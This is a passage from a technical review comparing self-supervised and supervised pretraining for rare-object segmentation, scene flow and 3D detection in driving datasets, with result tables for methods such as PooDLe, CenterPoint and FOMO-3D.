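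The table shows segmentation results on BDD100K with frozen features:

| Pretraining | mIoU, linear | Pixels correct, linear | mIoU, stronger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 55.0% | 26.1% |
| DINO on driving videos | 13.1% | 64.7% | 25.6% |
| FlowE on driving videos | 35.7% | 88.5% | 47.3% |
| PooDLe on driving videos | 39.2% | 89.2% | 49.9% |
| SL on ImageNet | 36.7% | 84.7% | 55.2% |
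| SL on ImageNet, then PooDLe | 44.7% | 90.7% | 54.1% |

With the linear probe, FlowE's pixel accuracy was almost four points higher than SL's, which on its own would suggest that SSL was clearly better, but its mIoU was a point lower. Wang and colleagues explain that FlowE favours large background classes, while supervised ImageNet features capture many small and rare classes but produce more false positives.

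PooDLe scored higher than SL on both measures with the linear probe, but SL was over five points ahead with the stronger segmentation network. PooDLe's small crops make small objects more prominent, a little like resampling, without needing labels.

This comparison changes the images as well as the labels. ImageNet photographs usually show one clear subject, and the classes are nearly balanced, whereas the driving videos are cluttered and their classes are imbalanced. SL's better results on rare classes could come from its labels or from its more suitable photographs. The table doesn't include an SSL network pretrained on ImageNet, which would help to separate these explanations.

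DINO's poor result also depends on the architecture. With a small vision Transformer trained for 300 epochs, DINO scored 29.6% on the same task under linear probing, compared with 13.1% with the ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs.

### What the cited scene-flow study measured

The driving study that Chan and colleagues cite, *Just Go with the Flow* (Mittal, Okorn and Held, 2019), trains a network to estimate scene flow, which is how each lidar point moves between two scans. Labelling this motion by hand is expensive, so the network learns from two losses that need no labels. The first penalises the distance between where the network moves each point and the nearest point in the next scan. The second penalises points that don't return to where they started when the network estimates the motion backwards.

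The network had already learned from labelled synthetic scenes. Mittal and colleagues then trained it on unlabelled nuScenes scans and on KITTI, a smaller driving dataset, and tested it on 50 KITTI scenes:

| Training on real scans | Average error | Points within 5 cm or 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 cm | 25.4% |
| SL on KITTI | 10.0 cm | 31.4% |
| SSL on nuScenes and KITTI | 10.5 cm | 46.5% |
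| SSL on nuScenes, then SL on KITTI | 9.1 cm | 47.9% |

This is good evidence that unlabelled scans can replace or supplement expensive labels. But Mittal and colleagues break down the errors by how far points moved and how densely they were packed, not by class, so none of their results concerns the long tail of rare objects.

The average error over points can also stay low when a model fails completely on small objects. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 cm between scans a tenth of a second apart. If pedestrians account for 1% of the points, treating them all as stationary adds only 0.14 cm to the average error.

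*I Can't Believe It's Not Scene Flow!* (Khatri, Vedder and colleagues, 2024) found this problem in later methods. It measured how much of each class's motion a method captured on Argoverse 2, another driving dataset. ZeroFlow, which learns without human labels, had an average error of only 4.9 cm but captured less than 20% of pedestrian motion. NSFP, another label-free method, captured less than 30%.

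Supervised methods also performed poorly, with the best earlier one capturing about 40% of pedestrian motion. Khatri and colleagues raised this to about 60% by training an object detector on labeled data with standard class rebalancing, then tracking the detected objects.

NSFP fits a small new network to each pair of scans and has no training set, so rare classes in training data can't explain its failure. Pedestrians are also common in Argoverse 2, but each one reflects few lidar points. Balancing the classes in a pretraining dataset would not remove that difficulty.

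### How far supervised changes improve rare-object detection

Peri and colleagues show how large the tail problem is for supervised detectors. The standard nuScenes benchmark leaves out some rare classes and merges others, such as children and construction workers, into "pedestrian". They retrained CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, on 18 separate classes and then changed it in three steps:

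| Version of CenterPoint | Car | Adult | Construction worker | Stroller | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 82.4% | 81.2% | 14.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| + shared final layers | 88.1% | 86.3% | 22.2% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| + broader labels | 88.6% | 86.9% | 25.3% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| + camera filter | 88.5% | 86.6% | 35.8% | 31.6% | 5.3% |

The original design has separate final layers for each group of similarly shaped classes, and these can overfit when there are few examples. Sharing most of the layers reduces overfitting. The broader labels train the detector to recognise a stroller as a member of a larger category as well as its own, which encourages it to reuse features from common classes. The camera filter discards any lidar detection that has no camera detection nearby.

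Stroller AP rose from 0.1% to 31.6%, and 22.9 of those 31.5 points came from the camera filter. The camera detector alone reached only 2.9% mAP on the group of classes with the fewest examples. The filter helped because cameras are better than lidar at recognising objects, although lidar is better at locating them. Much of the difficulty with strollers therefore came from the lidar sensor, and better pretraining on lidar alone could not supply details the sensor had not recorded.

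Children remained hard to detect. When Peri and colleagues stopped penalising confusion with related classes such as adults, AP was still only 15.2%, up from 5.3%, so such confusion was only part of the problem.

Adding synthetic examples can help too. In *LTDA-Drive*, Yurt, Ye and colleagues (2025) used image generators to replace some cars in KITTI with cyclists and pedestrians, which roughly doubled the number of cyclists, from 734 to 1,509. At moderate difficulty, AP for locating cyclists in 3D rose from 9.0% to 12.2%, while AP for cars fell from 43.7% to 43.2%. This detector also learned from labels.

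### Features learned outside driving data

A driving system can also use models trained on other data that includes many rare objects. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) combines lidar with two such models. OWLv2, which finds objects named in a text prompt, was trained on over 10 billion image-text pairs. Metric3Dv2 estimates depth from a single image and uses self-supervised features from DINOv2.

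On both nuScenes and a private highway dataset, the combined system outperformed earlier detectors trained only on driving data. SSL contributed through the depth model, but much of the help in recognising rare objects came from OWLv2, which learned from text and labelled boxes. As with caption-trained models on ImageNet-LT, objects rare in the driving data may have been common in the pretraining data.

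*RCDINO* (2025) tests self-supervised features more directly by adding DINOv2 features to an existing detector that uses radar and cameras. On nuScenes, mAP rose by only 0.7 points, while processing time per frame rose from 48.9 to 85.2 milliseconds. The original detector remained slightly better on cars and on one uncommon class, motorcycles.
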